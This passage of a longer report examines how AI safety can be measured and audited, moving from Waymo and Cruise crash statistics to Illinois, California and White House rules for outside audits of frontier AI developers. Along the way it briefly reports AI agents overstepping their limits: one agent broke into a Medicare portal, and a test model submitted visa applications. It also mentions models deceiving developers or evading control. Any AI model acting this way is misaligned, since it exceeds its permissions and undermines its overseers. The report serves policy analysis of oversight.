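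By the end of November Waymo had issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes. The other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, though TÜV SÜD had confirmed a similar ability on a closed course in 2024. The auditors may have been right at the time, since the software has changed and a busy junction is harder than a test track, but anyone relying on their review in 2026 would have been misled.

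The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a 9-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The crash belongs in the injury count. An investigation might determine whether a careful human driver would have avoided the child, which can't be determined from the count.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. The rule used earlier for KPMG's 900 clean tests also applies to miles. After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

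A commonly used figure for American drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. The national rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and at 1.4 the requirement falls to 214 million miles.

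A car twice as safe as human drivers could still fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports they studied. The absence of deaths over Waymo's 50 million miles rules out only rates above about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate for human drivers. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles, but it says it still lacks the mileage to judge deaths and reports them together with serious injuries. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways. Serious injuries are a more useful measure for now, because human drivers would have caused enough of them over the same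 distance for a large difference to show.

### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, held California permits to carry passengers without a driver when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver had hit the woman and thrown her into the car's path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

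The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by at first showing officials only video that ended before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

The permits were not evidence that the car would handle a person trapped underneath it, and regulators depended on the company to learn what had happened. But one crash cannot establish how dangerous Cruise's cars were overall. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's, including crashes with a human supervisor. It could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because the company had not published the necessary mileage data.

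### What general-purpose AI lacks

Measuring Waymo's safety requires mandatory crash reports, a count of miles driven and a baseline crash rate for human drivers. Reporting mileage is voluntary even for driverless cars, and IIHS wants better national data on it. Developers of general-purpose AI have no comparable duty to report everyday harm. Such a duty would still miss many injuries, because a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never tell the developer, whereas a crash leaves a damaged car.

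Developers can count conversations, but the risk varies more between conversations than between miles. A million requests for recipes carry far less risk than a million questions about drug doses, so a useful rate would need separate counts for each kind of use. Some uses have a natural human baseline. For example, a researcher could put the same questions to a medical chatbot and to nurses on a telephone helpline, then follow up the callers. But fraud committed with AI has to be compared with the amount of fraud there would have been without AI, which police databases don't record.

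## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has passed laws on who may audit AI companies, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Six AI companies have also promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. It is too early to know whether these audits will prevent harm, but it is already fairly clear what the auditors will examine.

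### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

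The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, incident response and the company's internal use of its models. The company chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but must describe them in the framework. The auditor checks that the framework covers the ten subjects and that the company follows it, but does not decide whether the thresholds are safe.

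Suppose two developers test how often their models enable a novice to plan a biological attack. The first promises to hold back any model that does so at least 20% of the time, but once releases a model before finishing the test. The second sets its threshold at 80%, which none of its models reaches, and always follows its policy. The auditor would probably report a breach at the first company and none at the second, although the first has the more cautious policy. Readers could notice this only by comparing the two policies, which are both public.

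The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. This gives a conscientious auditor some room to criticise weak controls. But any recommendations in the audit report concern how the company could comply better, not whether its framework is strict enough.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provisions do not mention testing a model, so an auditor may be able to rely on the company's own test records.

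The Act bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs before a reform reduced false reports.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may not see some of the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

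The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California has set rules for AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September. Under that law, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations" (approved outside assessors). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. The coalition is not a neutral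 observer, because it advised lawmakers on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones.

Verification under SB 813 is meant to show whether safeguards "perform as intended", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. This is a more direct test than checking whether a company followed its own policy, but a safeguard can perform as intended and still be too weak. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. An audit against the second set could address whether a company's precautions are adequate, but that depends largely on the standards the working groups write.

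The registry should keep out unqualified firms. However, if the state interprets "audit" broadly, the ban could also stop academics from testing products without the developer's permission. Edelman's study of website seals and the Cornell students' search for bias audits both depended on outsiders who didn't need anyone's approval.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. It sets no rules yet for access, independence or publication. Legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

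### The White House accord

According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce these commitments, though President Trump called them "morally binding".

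The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is still no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The order of these deadlines could cause a problem because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit, and the auditor might then help write them. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively. She argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord's main gap is that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

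One developer could hire its regular consultant to read documents for two weeks, while another hired an unconnected laboratory to attack its models for three months. Both would have met the December deadline. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the gap exists regardless. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

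| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, if large | No | Voluntary promise by six companies |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | Depends on standards still to come | Whether the company's controls work |
| Access | All reasonably necessary materials | Depends on standards still to come | – |
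| Independence | No financial interest, no pay tied to results | Auditors must register | Not defined |
| Who sees the results | The public, with redactions | Depends on standards still to come | A board committee |
| Start | January 2028 | Laws passed in 2026 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Its main advantage is speed, since the auditors should start a year before those in Illinois. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave the accord without breaking any law.

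Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules require independent audits and the state considers them equivalent. The accord probably does not qualify, because it cannot compel a company to do anything.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, because a company's claim to have an external auditor can mean almost anything. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole company.

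Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might send 1,000 such requests and find that the filter blocks 996. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.9%, so the test supports the claim for this version of the filter and for requests like those in the test. The auditor still has to take the company's word that every customer gets the same filter.

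An AAL-2 audit involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. Here the auditor might read the account settings and discover that the company has switched the filter off for certain business customers, who send 5% of all requests. If dangerous requests are equally common among these customers, the filter's overall success rate is

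$$0.95 \times 99.6\% \approx 94.6\%$$

The claim is false, even though the first auditor's test was honest and accurate. Interviews might also reveal that employees use an unfiltered version. That would matter because Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover systems that only the company uses. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal was such a system.

The settings and usage records could be incomplete. At AAL-3 an auditor would verify more of them independently, for example by checking that the records include all the traffic. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to affect the conclusions. For the filter, this might mean accounting for all the developer's computers, to show that the developer was not secretly running an unfiltered copy. Rival governments would probably want this much certainty before they relied on a treaty to limit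 AI.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They call for research and pilot projects on AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and more auditing would bring those organisations more work.

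The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into these levels. Its access to internal documents and controls resembles AAL-2, but an auditor could apparently complete it without sending any requests to the filter. Brundage and colleagues also go further than Illinois by wanting auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and to choose their own measures. An auditor with that freedom could object to the developer's 80% threshold in the earlier example.

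### When a finding should expire

An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their models and the surrounding software, and users change their behavior. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

The filter's auditor might state that the 99% figure applies only to version 3.2 and only while no customers are exempt. When the developer installs version 3.3, the finding lapses until someone repeats the test. The auditor could automate much of the retesting by sending the filter a fresh sample of requests every night.

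Management changes more slowly than models do, so a yearly review may be enough to check who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues would add further reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Illinois requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, but the independent audit is annual. If a developer releases a model every two months, customers will start using several models that no auditor has reviewed under the Act.

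### Which harms count

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on audits of hiring software as an example of a law that is too narrow.

Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades human control. A chatbot whose bad medical advice seriously injured 200 patients in 200 separate conversations would not meet the definition.

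Lawmakers have a reason to focus on disasters, because injured patients can sue a chatbot company, but no lawsuit could undo a pandemic. Still, a hospital choosing a chatbot would learn little from a clean Illinois audit about the danger to its patients. Brundage and colleagues propose audits with a wider scope, including false medical information, addiction to AI and AI's role in self-harm.

### Immature methods, secrecy and cost

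Some industry groups object to the Illinois audit requirement, according to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. One argument against compulsory audits is that the methods are not ready. Assessors still find it very hard to design tests that measure what they intend, or to predict how people will use a system, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most (Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026)).

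Illinois partly avoids this problem by not prescribing a particular test. But it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and standards for outside assessments of AI developers are only beginning to emerge. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. Delaying audits would not necessarily help, because auditors will improve their methods partly by using them on real companies.

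Secrecy is a more practical concern, because an auditor who knows how a developer protects its unreleased models is another person whom spies could bribe or hack. Illinois lawmakers added rules on confidential information and auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under controlled conditions. It is harder to decide how much a company can redact before the published report becomes useless.

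The companies Illinois covers should be able to afford an audit, since even a $5 million one would cost at most 1% of their revenue. Smaller developers would struggle to pay that much, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude them. They might still have to pay for an audit if large customers began to demand the same one from every supplier, as happened with SOC 2.

### Finding enough qualified auditors

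The British government counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, but its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market and face numerous barriers. The department projects that the whole market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year. Firms that grow that fast may have trouble hiring enough experienced people.

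An auditor of a frontier developer needs an unusual mix of skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers manipulate them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. An accountant might confirm that a company ran all its planned tests but not notice that the tests were too easy, while a machine-learning researcher might notice this but fail to ask who can override the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms with different strengths work together.

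Auditors also need information, and developers control most of it. Developers usually grant access through private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result. Registration cannot solve this, because developers can still refuse registered auditors the documents they need. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to the relevant materials, which is a significant improvement.

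Supporters of auditing also rely on reputation to keep auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved Enron's fraudulent accounts. The example is also evidence against relying on reputation, because Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway. Reputation will have less effect on AI auditors if redactions hide their mistakes.

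Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms. They call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

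### Could anyone compare the developers' records?

The Illinois law will produce some data on harm. According to Carahsoft, developers must start reporting "critical safety incidents" in January 2027, a year before the audits begin. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

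Few events will count as incidents. The theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not count, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The official number of incidents could therefore stay at zero even if AI agents broke into many more websites.

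The public will also learn little about individual companies. From January 2029, the state will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information, and the incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. If the 2029 report mentioned three incidents, outsiders could not tell whether one developer had caused all three. State officials will know, but the law does not require developers to report how many people used the model or how many tasks it carried out, so officials could not calculate the rate of incidents per user or per task.

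The law also unintentionally creates a comparison group. All developers of frontier models must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must undergo audits. State researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold, or compare incidents in 2027 with those after the audits start. However, few companies below the threshold can afford to train such large models, and those above it have more users. With so few companies and such rare incidents, neither comparison is likely to detect even a large benefit from audits.

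The accord's signatories include no such comparison group, because all six promised to hire auditors by the same date. Some will probably finish their audits sooner than others, but those that finish first may already have been the best managed.

Reports of less serious incidents would be more useful. In October the federal task force that oversees the accord told AI companies to report rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Events like this are probably much more common than catastrophes, so researchers could learn something from a few years of reports. They would need each developer's name, the number of runs by its agents, and the share of those runs it reviewed,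 because a company that reviews more runs will find more misbehaviour.

With those figures, researchers could also test whether the audits predict incidents. Illinois auditors must describe every material breach of the law that they find. A researcher could count the breaches in each developer's first report, then check whether the developers with the most breaches had more incidents per million runs over the next two years. If they did not, the audits might still record compliance accurately, but customers would have little reason to treat a clean report as a sign of a safer product.
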